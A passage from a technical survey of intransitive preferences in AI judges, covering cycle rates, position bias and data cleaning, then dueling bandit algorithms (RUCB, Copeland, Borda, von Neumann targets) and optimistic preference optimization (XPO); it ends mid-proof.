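Ties account for nearly all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 21% rate. GPT-4-Turbo forms cycles most often when the three models being compared are about equally good, as one would expect if near-ties cause cycles. Even then, its rate is far below the 25% that coin flips would give.

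A judge that rarely forms cycles can still be a poor judge. For example, one that always picked the longer answer would never form a cycle. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo, which struggles to tell good answers from bad, relies on fixed biases such as a bias toward longer answers.

### The order of the answers

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Whether it creates cycles depends on how the researchers arrange the comparisons. In the extreme case, a judge always picks the first answer. If the lower-numbered model always goes first, the verdicts follow the numbering and there are no cycles. If the order is random for each pair, either model is equally likely to win, and a quarter of triples are cyclic on average. If the judge sees both orders and the researchers average the results, every pair is a tie.

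GPT-3.5-Turbo comes close to this extreme. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order changed its preference on at least one of the three pairs. GPT-4-Turbo did better, but for the three closest models, all three of its preferences stayed the same after the swap on only 217 of the 805 instructions. One of those 217 was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. Without the tie band, the counts were one and 22, so 22 of the 23 violations involved at least one pair on which the judge's preference depended on the order. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias can't be the whole explanation, since some violations remain without it, but for this set of models only one does.

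They also asked the judge to reason before answering. This made it less sensitive to order, raising the number of instructions with stable preferences from 217 to 301, but non-transitive cases also rose, from 68 to 153. One possible reason is that after reasoning, the judge puts nearly all its probability on one answer each time, so two opposite answers average very close to one half. A checklist of things to look for, without the reasoning, barely changed the count.

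Averaging over both presentation orders doesn't necessarily remove a cycle. If the judge gives A a 95% chance of beating B in one order and 15% in the other, the average is 55%, so A beats B in the preference matrix. A preference learner trained on these comparisons has to deal with any resulting cycle, even if it doesn't reflect a settled preference.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Cycles on individual instructions mostly disappear in overall win rates. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates of the 20 models. When they instead used one call per comparison in a random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

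Even without cycles, the ranking depended on the baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, once with each model as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% had the same place in a given pair of rankings. In the terms used earlier, a fixed baseline is a comparator distribution with all its weight on one opponent.

Strong stochastic transitivity would prevent this. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates. When this holds, the stronger model in any pair does at least as well against every possible baseline, so every baseline gives the same order. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy this condition, but the judge's preferences slightly violated it. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split their direct contests evenly,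 yet GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, while GPT-4o beat it only 68% of the time.

With 805 instructions, each of those last two win rates has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so some of the reshuffling is probably due to chance. Xu and colleagues' remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%, after correcting for answer length in both cases.

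### Rare among triples, common among documents

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked at how cycles are spread across articles. They took eight machine-written summaries of each of 30 articles from the SummEval dataset. Four AI judges compared every pair of summaries of the same article on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Depending on the judge and the criterion, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cycles, but between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one.

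Both figures can be true because each article's eight summaries form 56 triples. Thirty articles have 1,680 triples, so a rate of 0.8% amounts to 13 or 14 cycles. Llama-3.1-70B had this rate on coherence, and its cycles were spread across ten articles, with at most two in each.

Gupta and Kumar describe the cycles as concentrated in a few difficult documents, which fits Mistral Small much better than Llama-3.1-70B, whose cycles are hardly concentrated. If each triple judged by Llama independently had a 0.8% chance of being a cycle, about 36% of articles would contain one, close to the 33% observed. For Mistral Small, the 4.1% rate on coherence would put a cycle in about 90% of articles under the same assumption, but only half had any. One article had 17. The maximum for eight options is 20 three-way cycles, by a formula that Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, take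 from classical work on paired comparisons. Coin flips would produce 14 on average, so the judge's verdicts on that article were no more consistent than guessing.

Triples aren't independent, since one odd verdict can create several cycles. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, it forms six cyclic triples, one for each summary in between. Reversing two neighbours instead creates no cycles, because the two just trade places in the ranking.

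Few of Llama-3.1-70B's cycles are likely to leave a learner without a best summary. When a set of eight summaries has exactly one three-way cycle, the order is consistent except for the three summaries in the cycle, which form a block that can sit in any of six positions. The set lacks a Condorcet winner only when that block is at the top. If all six positions were equally likely, about two of the 30 articles would have no best summary, out of the ten with cycles. Less consistent judges would leave more articles without one.

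It isn't clear how many of these cycles would reappear if the experiment were repeated. Gupta and Kumar asked about each pair three times, so they couldn't split the calls evenly between the two orders. Three calls are also unreliable when the judge only slightly prefers one summary. If it prefers that summary 60% of the time, independently on each call, the majority of three favors the other summary 35% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B had cycles on the most articles when judging fluency, on which the summaries barely differ.

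### Looking for stable cycles

To distinguish a stable cycle from near-ties and order effects, researchers need to show the judge each pair in both orders, repeat each comparison often enough to tell which option the judge picks more than half the time, and compare the number of cycles with the number expected from noise alone. Varying the wording of the question also helps, because a developer can learn little about the judge from a cycle that depends on one phrasing.

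Newer measurements of how often AI judges form cycles vary widely. Jahan and colleagues had models judge long answers to questions, and report cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. They leave out triples in which one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, so their rates are somewhat higher than they would be over all triples.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six small judges, including GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, on school texts and student essays. They showed each pair in both orders and treated a verdict that flipped as a tie. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge on both collections. In nearly all the violations, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A didn't tie with C. Violations of this kind made up 4% to 29% of triples. Verdicts flipped mostly on close pairs. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini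 kept its verdict on 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but on only 66% of the closest ones.

*TrustJudge* (2025) supports the same conclusion. According to Brocai and Becker, ties account for 85–90% of the violations it found. Its "circular" inconsistency category also includes cases where A beats B, B beats C and A only ties with C, so the category's rate overstates how often true cycles occur.

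Brocai and Becker found no cycles, which is good evidence against strong cycles, but their test is too strict to rule out weak ones. Two calls per pair are far too few to detect a 55% win rate, and a moderate position bias can easily hide a preference that weak by turning the pair into a tie.

The most thorough controls are in Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They tested seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, on 50 jokes, 50 characters in moral dilemmas, 50 cities and 50 isotopes. Each model compared pairs of these items repeatedly, in both orders, under four wordings and with random labels. Chawla and colleagues then simulated how far the results would depart from strong stochastic transitivity if each model had a single ranking plus noise. The actual departures were larger than the simulated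 ones, even with wording and order held fixed.

Strong stochastic transitivity can fail without a cycle. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 70%, the order is still A, B, C, but strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 90% of the time. So Chawla and colleagues' test doesn't measure how often cycles occur. The average excess departure ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to about 9 points for the much smaller OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

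Chawla and colleagues give one example of an actual cycle. Asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. They suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings, much as Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people. In many cases, a mixture of rankings predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ranking did.

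The same pattern appears on questions of fact, so it needn't mean that the model holds several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city sizes fit a mixture of rankings in which Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, is third in some and 41st in another. City sizes have a true order, so these placements are mistakes, and more sampling won't remove them because they are systematic.

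A judge's verdicts can also be highly repeatable even when they are inconsistent with one another. Pokharel and colleagues measured both properties in three small models that decided which homeless households or emergency patients should come first. Llama-3-8B formed the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen2.5-7B formed the most on three of them, yet its final rankings changed least between runs. Its cycles may have been the same in each run, or they may have been random and averaged out in the final ranking.

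Pokharel and colleagues also found that the rate of cycles stays constant as the number of cases grows, whereas it falls towards zero in their Bradley-Terry simulation. This is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry than it looks, because they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets from the same data. For any judge, a random subset has, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the whole set.

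These results suggest that strong, stable cycles are rare in AI judgments, but that weak ones appear in many sets of eight or more answers. The judges are all small or older models, though, and stronger models may behave differently.

### Cleaning cycles out of the data

Many researchers treat cycles as errors to remove. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with PGED, a method that combines several judges. In the paper's 2024 version, each judge's preferences become a graph, with a weighted arrow for each preference. PGED adds up the weights across judges, breaks every cycle by removing arrows with the smallest possible total weight, and ranks each answer by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows.

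In the running example, the weakest arrow runs from B to C, with a probability of 0.6. Removing it gives the ranking C, A, B. This is a sensible correction if the 0.6 was a fluke, but if it was accurate, the method has deleted a real majority preference and ranked C first even though it loses to B, which is ranked last.

Hu and colleagues prove that PGED can recover the true preference structure, but the guarantee is of little use if the true preferences are cyclic. In practice, three small judges combined with PGED outperformed the much larger Qwen2-72B, though some of the gain may come from pooling alone. *Who can we trust?* (2026) also pools several judges, but estimates how reliable each one is.

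Gupta and Kumar applied a similar repair to each judge separately, reversing as few of its verdicts as possible to eliminate the cycles. Compared with ranking by win rate, this improved agreement with human rankings for one judge, worsened it for another and left it unchanged for two. They conclude that the cycles are sparse noise. But there were only eight systems to rank, and each change came from a single pair swapping places, so the test had little chance of supporting any other conclusion.

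*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cleans the data used to train AI judges. It draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison and looks for groups of answers in which the arrows lead from any member to any other. Every cycle lies inside such a group. ELSPR then discards the comparisons that create the cycles. Training the judge on the rest reduced non-transitivity on AlpacaEval by 13.8%.

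Yu and colleagues also had people judge some of the comparisons. Agreement between annotators was 34.4% on the discarded data and 52.6% on the cleaned data. So people also find the comparisons that create cycles hard, as we would expect if the answers were nearly equal in quality.

But a genuine cycle in a population would also produce low agreement. In the even three-way split described earlier, people divide two to one on every pair. Two people chosen at random then agree 5/9 of the time, or about 56%, barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips. We therefore can't use agreement on separate pairs to tell a population with a cycle from one with no preference at all.

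The model's agreement with human judgments is more informative. Its labels matched them 51.2% of the time on the discarded data and 80.6% on the cleaned data. If the model had learned a majority cycle from a population split three ways like this, its labels would match a random person's choice two-thirds of the time. The 51.2% match suggests that most of the discarded labels were noise in the model, although the comparison is less exact if annotators could declare ties. Whether people's own preferences form cycles on these answers would have to be tested separately, with enough human votes on all three pairs of each triple to establish the majority preference on each pair.

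Cleaning also removes evidence a later researcher would need. Once the cycles are gone, some reward function must correctly predict the direction of every remaining comparison, by Liu and colleagues' argument. A good fit to the cleaned data is therefore not evidence that the original preferences came from a reward function.

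## Dueling bandits without a Condorcet winner

If a developer leaves the cycles in the data, the learner has to handle them. The dueling bandit, in which the learner compares K options two at a time, is the simplest setting for seeing how. The learner may also compare an option with itself, which yields no information but is the ideal choice once the learner is sure that the option is the best.

### A champion and a challenger

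Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, designed RUCB for lists that have a Condorcet winner. RUCB's upper estimate of the chance that option i beats option j is

u(i, j) = (wins of i over j)/n + √(α ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the learner has compared the two, t is the current round, and α is a constant above 1/2 that sets how much the learner explores. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as n grows, and it creeps up again if the learner neglects the pair. Each round has three steps:

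1. Pick a champion at random from the options whose upper estimates against all the others are at least one half.
2. Pick as challenger the option with the highest upper estimate against the champion. The champion itself competes for this place with a fixed value of one half, so it faces itself only when every other option looks sure to lose to it.
3. Compare the two and record the result.

Suppose V is the Condorcet winner and RUCB compares two other options, with i as champion and j as challenger. RUCB only picks i as champion if its upper estimate against j is at least one half. It picks j as challenger because j's upper estimate against i is at least as high as V's, which is in turn at least V's true win rate against i. The confidence interval for i's chance of beating j must therefore contain both one half and i's true chance of beating V. These differ by Δ, the margin by which V beats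 i, so the interval is at least Δ wide. After n comparisons of i and j, its width at round t is 2√(α ln t / n), so RUCB can't compare them again once n exceeds 4α ln t / Δ².

A similar argument limits comparisons that involve V. With α = 0.51 and a margin of 0.1, each such pair is compared at most about 2,800 times in a million rounds. Adding up the limits for all pairs shows that regret grows only as log t. But every step of the proof relies on V, an option that beats whichever champion the learner picks.

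### RUCB on a cycle

In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.7. B drops out first as a possible champion because it loses to A by the widest margin. A drops out next, and C drops out last because its loss to B is the narrowest. If the observed win rates match the true ones and α is 0.51, the value Zoghi and colleagues used in their experiments, all three have dropped out after about 400 rounds: 20 comparisons of A with B, 75 of A with C, and 305 of B with C.

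The rule for an empty list is to pick the champion at random from all the options. The challenger is then whichever option beats that champion. Here are the upper estimates after 1,000 rounds, for the row beating the column:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Every row has an entry below one half, so no arm qualifies as champion and RUCB picks one at random. The challenger is the arm with the highest entry in the picked arm's column, which is C if the pick is A, A if it is B, and B if it is C. RUCB therefore compares each of the three pairs a third of the time for as long as it runs. All three intervals keep shrinking, so the list of possible champions stays empty apart from an occasional fluke.

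This gives each option a third of the learner's choices. Any three-way cycle produces this even split, whether the margins are one point or forty, so the split doesn't reflect how good the options are. Stopping doesn't help either, because RUCB's final answer is the option that beats the most others, and here all three tie.

Zoghi and colleagues had some reason to assume a Condorcet winner, since more than 97% of the sets they could draw from their 64 search rankers had one. When *Copeland Dueling Bandits* tested RUCB on a five-ranker problem with no Condorcet winner, RUCB's regret grew linearly.

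### Choosing what to count as regret

Is an even split a bad result? With no Condorcet winner to measure regret against, the answer depends on which target takes its place:

| Target | Loss from comparing two options | RUCB's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland winner | Twice the highest share of rivals beaten, minus the shares for the two options | 0 |
| Borda winner | Twice the highest Borda score, minus the scores of the two options | 0.20 |
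| Von Neumann winner | Average margin by which the best fixed option would have beaten the two | 0.07 |

The three standards use different scales, so the sizes of these numbers aren't comparable, but it matters whether each is zero or a positive constant. RUCB has zero regret under the Copeland standard because each option beats exactly one other, so all three are winners. Under the other two standards, its regret grows linearly with time.

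In the von Neumann row, the "best fixed option" is the single option that would have done best over the whole run, so the loss is defined for the run as a whole, not for each round. Against RUCB's even split, that option is A, which would win 56.7% of the time.

### Aiming for the Copeland winner

*Copeland Dueling Bandits* introduces Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB), an algorithm that keeps RUCB's upper estimates and adds lower ones. It works by "optimism followed by pessimism". CCB uses the upper estimates to count how many rivals each option might still beat, and picks an option with the highest count. It then looks for an opponent likely to prove that choice wrong. It considers only rivals whose contest with the chosen option is still undecided, and prefers those that look likely to win, especially if they have clearly beaten the option before. CCB drops an option from its shortlist of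 likely winners once that option's most optimistic count falls below another option's most pessimistic count.

The expected regret is of order

(K² + (C + L) K ln T) / Δ²

where C is the number of Copeland winners, L is the number of rivals each of them loses to, and Δ is the smallest of the margins that matter for identifying them. If C and L stay small, the part that grows with time is proportional to K ln T, much as for algorithms that assume a Condorcet winner. The K² term can still dominate in practice. With 200 options, ln T would have to exceed 200 before K ln T caught up with it, which means more than 10⁸⁶ rounds. A second algorithm in the same paper, Scalable Copeland Bandits, removes this term at the price of an extra factor of log K in the other.

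So optimistic exploration extends quite easily to problems without a Condorcet winner, provided that the goal is to find a Copeland winner. That goal doesn't help in the running example, where all three options tie. Once CCB has resolved the three contests, it mostly picks A, B or C at random and compares it with itself. A third of these picks are B, which loses to A nine times out of ten, but the Copeland regret is still zero.

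A Copeland winner can also lose to an option that isn't a Copeland winner. In the five-option matrix of Dudík and colleagues mentioned earlier, the fourth option is the sole Copeland winner because it beats three rivals, while no other option beats more than two. Yet the first option beats it 75% of the time, so if a search company switched to the fourth option, three in four of its users would prefer the first.

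### Aiming for the Borda winner

A Borda winner also always exists, and it seems easy to find at first. Zoghi and colleagues argued that finding it needs "no special methods". When an option is compared with randomly chosen opponents, its average win rate is its Borda score, up to a constant adjustment if the opponent can be the option itself. Any ordinary bandit algorithm can therefore treat the result of each comparison as a reward.

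*Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) explains that when an option is tested against random opponents, regret grows as √T if only the option under test counts toward it. If both options in a round count, the random opponents add a fixed amount of regret per round on average, however well the learner chooses the other option, so regret grows linearly.

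The obvious fix is to compare random pairs for the first m rounds and then play the apparent winner against itself. After m rounds, the error in each score is about √(K/m), so total regret is roughly m from exploring plus T√(K/m) from settling on a slightly worse option. Choosing m to balance the two gives K^(1/3) T^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. With ten options and a million rounds, this rate gives about 21,500, compared with 3,200 for √(KT), the usual rate in ordinary bandits.

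The extra regret comes from having to compare poor options. Wu and colleagues build their hard case from a group of good options and a group of bad ones. The good options tie with each other and beat the bad ones about three-quarters of the time. One good option beats the bad ones slightly more often than the other good options do, which makes it the Borda winner. Comparing good options with each other doesn't help identify the winner, so the learner has to compare good options with bad ones, and every such comparison adds about 0.25 to the regret.

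Optimistic exploration does not solve this problem, because it relies on learning about an option by trying it. Here the information about the best option comes from comparisons that include an option known to be bad.

Whether those comparisons do harm depends on the application. A search engine that mixes in results from a bad ranker annoys its users, but a paid annotator is no worse off reading one bad answer and one good one than reading two good ones. In cases like the annotator's, we might count only the regret of the better option, which is called weak regret. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) proves a bound of order √(KT log K) for weak Borda regret, even if an adversary changes the preference matrix every round. So the T^(2/3) rate is partly a result of how regret is defined.

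### What duplicates do to the target

A more serious objection to both targets is that they depend on how many copies of each option are on the list. An extra copy of A in the running example was enough to make C the winner by both measures. Adding copies of C does something stranger:

| Copies of C | Borda score of A | of B | of each C | Borda winner | Copeland winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
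| 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 | A | all tie |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.53 | C | B |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.51 | B | B |

With two copies of C, A's score is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.50, while each C scores (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.5)/3 = 0.53, because the copies tie with each other. B now beats two options and every other option beats one, so B is the sole Copeland winner. At six copies, B is also the Borda winner. Each of the three responses has therefore been the Borda winner in turn, although the preferences never changed. The von Neumann winner gives the copies of C a total of 4/7 in every row, with 1/7 for A and 2/7 for B.

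The Copeland column counts only outright wins. Dudík and colleagues tried three ways of scoring ties on their own example with three tied winners. Under all three, duplicating one winner caused another to stop being a winner.

Near-copies are also a practical problem for the algorithms. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* assumes in its bounds that no two options tie exactly, on the grounds that rankers are complex, highly engineered systems. This seems reasonable for rankers but much less plausible for a language model's responses, where two answers may differ only by a comma. Scalable Copeland Bandits repeats each contest until a winner is clear, which could take an impractical number of comparisons when the options are paraphrases.

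### A target that always exists

The von Neumann winner exists for every preference matrix, because the preference game is symmetric and neither player has an advantage. But the learner doesn't know the matrix, so it has to find the right mixture by playing. Dudík and colleagues use sparring, an idea from earlier work by Ailon and colleagues, in which two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm play each other. Each copy names an option, and the learner compares the two. The copy that named the winner receives +1 and the other receives −1. The algorithm has to tolerate changing rewards, because each copy faces an opponent that is also learning. Dudík and colleagues use Exp4.P.

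Exp4.P guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each copy's total reward is at least what any fixed option would have earned against the same opponents, minus an error of order √(KT log(K/δ)). When the two guarantees are added, the copies' rewards cancel because one copy's gain is always the other's loss. The total margin by which any fixed option would have beaten all the options played is therefore at most the sum of the two errors. This margin equals the von Neumann regret up to a constant factor. The proof doesn't require a Condorcet winner, transitivity or a reward function.

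The result extends to choices that depend on context, such as a user's query. The options then become policies, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of their number, but the algorithm's running time and memory grow in proportion to the number itself. Dudík and colleagues also give two methods that avoid this by calling a standard classification algorithm as a subroutine, but the regret of these methods grows as T^(2/3).

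### How fast, and in what sense

*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) analyses sparring between two copies of the Tsallis-INF algorithm. If there is a Condorcet winner, regret over T rounds grows only as log T. Otherwise the bound also has a term of order √(T(2s − 2)), where s is the number of options that the von Neumann winner uses. In the running example s is 3, so this term is 2√T. Over a million rounds √T is 1,000 and ln T is about 14, so the cycle makes the guarantee much weaker, though actual regret may not be much worse.

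Options outside the cycle add only logarithmic terms. If three of 100 options form a cycle at the top, the main term is still 2√T, while a worst-case bound of √(KT) would give 10√T. This improvement is useful because the von Neumann winner hardly ever used more than three rankers in the search data described earlier.

These guarantees all apply to the run as a whole, so an algorithm with low regret can still play poorly in any given round. If one copy favours A, the other does well to switch to C, the first then switches to B, and so on around the cycle. The average over time can approach 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 without either copy ever settling on those probabilities. Dudík and colleagues therefore output the average of one copy's strategies, whose distance from a von Neumann winner shrinks as 1/√T.

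Making the last iterate converge is harder than making the average iterate converge. *The Harder Path* (2026) considers players who see only their own payoffs, as sparring copies do. It proves that the last iterate can't converge faster than about T^(−1/4) by a strict measure of error, or T^(−1/3) on average, compared with T^(−1/2) for the average iterate. But a dueling bandit learner picks both options itself, so it doesn't need to hide one copy's choice from the other.

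*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to close the gap. Its algorithm works in stages, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of a stage, it estimates the whole matrix from the previous stage's comparisons and solves the resulting game with a penalty that keeps every option's probability above zero. It then plays that solution until the stage ends. With high probability, the duality gap at every round t is of order K²√(log(K log t)/t).

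This is the best recent guarantee for the von Neumann target, but the K² makes it weak when there are many options. With 100 options, the bound is uninformative until t is well above 100 million. Hait and colleagues suspect that K² is not optimal. Their method beat five alternatives in tests over ten million rounds, but both test games were simulated security problems, not preference matrices.

A learner can't safely discard bad options as it goes. Suppose X always beats Y, X and Z tie, and Y beats Z by a tiny unknown margin. Z looks as good as X, and the learner can only discover its weakness by comparing it with Y, a bad option. In general, judging an option in a game requires knowing how it does against the opponent most likely to beat it, and that opponent may itself be bad. The same difficulty arises with the Borda target, where it makes the slower T^(2/3) rate unavoidable, but √T is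 still possible here.

Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, proves a faster rate for a weaker guarantee. A learner who sees the opponent's choices can keep its Nash regret to order log² T in any fixed game, including games with cycles. Nash regret is the shortfall from the value of the game, which in a preference game means winning half the time. Minimizing it is sensible when someone else picks the opponent, but useless when the learner picks both options, because two copies that always chose A would each win half the time and have zero Nash regret, even though C beats A 70% of the time.

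### Optimism aimed at the equilibrium

Sparring doesn't use optimism, but optimistic methods also work for games. The standard approach keeps an upper estimate for every entry of the matrix, solves the game as if these estimates were true, and plays the resulting mixed strategy. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020) proves that this keeps Nash regret to order √T, even against an opponent who can work out the best reply to every strategy. It also gives a counterexample showing that Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn plausible matrix instead of the most favourable one, lacks this guarantee.

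Optimism isn't always the fastest approach. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023) describes a two-by-two game in which the optimistic method's Nash regret grows at least as fast as √(T log T), while other algorithms achieve log² T. The optimistic method probably does worse because its strategy shifts too slowly when the opponent's play changes. Zhang's faster algorithm is still partly optimistic, since it treats any entry sampled too rarely as a certain win.

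A learner that picks both options can use an optimistic rule derived directly from RUCB's upper estimates. It draws both options from a mixture x that would be a best reply to itself if every upper estimate were true. The game is symmetric, so Nash's theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists.

Suppose the true probabilities lie within their confidence intervals. Then each option's true win rate against x is at most its upper estimate, which, by the choice of x, is at most x's upper estimate against itself. Since x wins exactly half the time against itself in the observed data, its upper estimate against itself is one half plus the average bonus over pairs drawn from x. The duality gap of x is therefore at most the average bonus on the comparison the learner is about to make.

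So whenever x is far from equilibrium, the next comparison tends to have a large bonus, and making it reduces that bonus. Over T rounds the bonuses total at most about K√(T log T), so the average gap goes to zero. Hait and colleagues cite published algorithms for general games that achieve the same √T growth through optimism. They also point out that optimistic learners never quite stop trying bad options, so the guarantee covers most rounds but not the last one.

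On the running example, this rule plays close to 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while RUCB, with the same upper estimates, keeps splitting its choices evenly. Optimism fails in RUCB only because RUCB searches for an option that beats all the others. Optimism works with or without a cycle when it is used to find the equilibrium, which every preference matrix has.

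## Optimistic preference optimization when a reward exists

RUCB keeps an upper estimate for every pair of options, which is infeasible for a language model because it has far too many possible responses. Optimistic methods for language models instead change the training loss so that the policy favors responses that could still turn out to be good. Their guarantees assume Bradley-Terry preferences, under which there is always a best response, and the question is how many comparisons it takes to find it.

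### How passive exploration gets stuck

Online DPO can stay stuck for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β. Xie and colleagues prove this with an example that has two responses, a good one with reward 1 and an ordinary one with reward 1/2. The reference policy produces the good one with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), which is about 4 in a million at β = 0.01.

The first two samples are almost certain to both be the ordinary response. When a response is compared with itself, the two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel, so every policy has the same loss, log 2. The learner therefore has no reason to leave the reference policy, and the next round goes the same way. In the proof, the learner chooses only between the reference policy and the optimal one, and ties go to the reference policy. The good response has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 1/(2ε) rounds. At β = 0.01, 1/(2ε) is the 134,000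 rounds mentioned earlier.

Switching to the good response would raise the reward by 1/2 and add a KL penalty of β log(1/ε) = 1/8, so the stuck learner is about 3/8 short of the optimum.

A small β makes extremely rare responses worth finding, and a passive learner has to wait for them to come up by chance. If a response has a reward advantage of g, switching to it is worthwhile whenever its probability under the reference policy is above exp(−g/β). The small β does not itself slow the learner, because for a fixed reference policy the wait is about 1/(2ε) rounds regardless of β. In the proof, however, ε shrinks along with β.

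### XPO step by step

XPO changes Online DPO in two places, the choice of the second response and the loss:

1. Start with the reference policy π₀ and an empty dataset.
2. In each round, draw a prompt and sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
3. Ask the judge which is better, and add the labelled pair to the dataset.
4. Take as the next policy the π that minimises α · (sum of log π(ỹ)) + (sum of the DPO losses). The first sum runs over all the reference policy's responses ỹ so far, and the second over all the labelled pairs.
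5. After the last round, return whichever of the policies so far has the highest KL-penalised reward.

The constant α sets the strength of the optimism. With α = 0, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. With α above zero, the loss also penalizes the learned policy for assigning high probability to the reference policy's responses.

The second response has to come from a fixed policy. Xie and colleagues report that if both responses come from the current policy, the learner can fail to explore at small β, even when the reference policy produces good responses often enough. Their theorem allows any fixed policy in place of the reference policy.

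### Why the extra term is optimistic

Nothing in the extra term looks like an estimate of uncertainty. The link to optimism comes from the formula behind DPO, r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, where π is the optimal policy for the reward r. The last term, β log Z, turns out to equal V, the highest penalised reward that any policy can reach under r. Averaging the formula over the reference policy's responses gives

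V − (average of r under π₀) = −β · (average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) under π₀)

The left side is how much the best policy would gain over the reference policy. On the right side, only π can vary. A policy that gives the reference responses a low probability therefore corresponds to a reward function under which this gain is large. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the extra term selects the most optimistic one, whose reward function allows the largest gain.

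Suppose the reference policy gives a familiar answer 99% of the time and a novel one 1% of the time, with β = 0.2. The learner has no data on the novel answer yet, so these two hypotheses fit equally well:

| Novel answer's reward advantage | Optimal policy's chance of giving it | Average of log π under π₀ | Gain over the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −0.056 | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | −0.912 | 0.171 |

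XPO adopts the second hypothesis and gives the novel answer 60% of the time. If the answer is as good as that hypothesis predicts, the learner has found a good answer. Otherwise, the novel answer soon loses some comparisons with the familiar one, the DPO loss for the second hypothesis rises, and the learner drops that hypothesis. Unlike RUCB, XPO adopts a single optimistic hypothesis about all the rewards together.

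The extra term can reward a policy for moving probability to nonsense. The DPO loss depends only on the probability ratios between responses that have been compared with each other, so a policy can lower the probability of all of them by the same factor and move the freed probability to nonsense without changing the loss. XPO's theorem limits the damage by assuming that no policy in the class departs too far from the reference policy. Beyond that, the learner relies on the next comparisons, where the nonsense would lose.

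### The guarantee

The theorem makes three assumptions besides Bradley-Terry. The set of policies Π that the learner searches must contain the optimal policy. Rewards must lie in a range of length R. β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must stay between −B and B for every policy π in Π and every response y.

The difficulty of exploring then depends on the coverability of Π, written C. C is the largest ratio π(y)/μ(y) over all policies π in Π and all responses y, where μ is a single distribution over responses, chosen to make that largest ratio as small as possible. For a single prompt, C equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in Π gives to that response. C is close to 1 if the policies overlap heavily. If Π contains 1,000 policies that each always give a different response, C is 1,000, and the learner may have to try them all.

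In the two-response example, C is at most 2. Guarantees for passive exploration depend instead on how well the reference policy covers the other policies, as measured by the largest ratio π(y)/π₀(y), which is about 268,000 at β = 0.01.

With a suitable α, Xie and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, XPO's final policy falls short of the best penalised reward by at most a constant times

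(B + R) · e^(2R) · √( C · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T )

after T comparisons. For a shortfall of at most s, the learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to C log|Π|/s², up to logarithmic factors and the factors in B and R. The exponential in 1/β has gone.

The theorem bounds the number of comparisons the learner needs, assuming it can minimise the loss exactly in every round. The extra term makes this a non-convex problem, which Xie and colleagues expect to get harder as β shrinks. The theorem also doesn't determine how large C is for a real language model. Without further structure, the only upper bound on C is the number of possible responses, which is extremely large.

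The proof splits the shortfall of any policy π into two parts. Let e(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y), the error in the reward that π implies for response y, and let π* be the optimal policy. Then the shortfall of π equals

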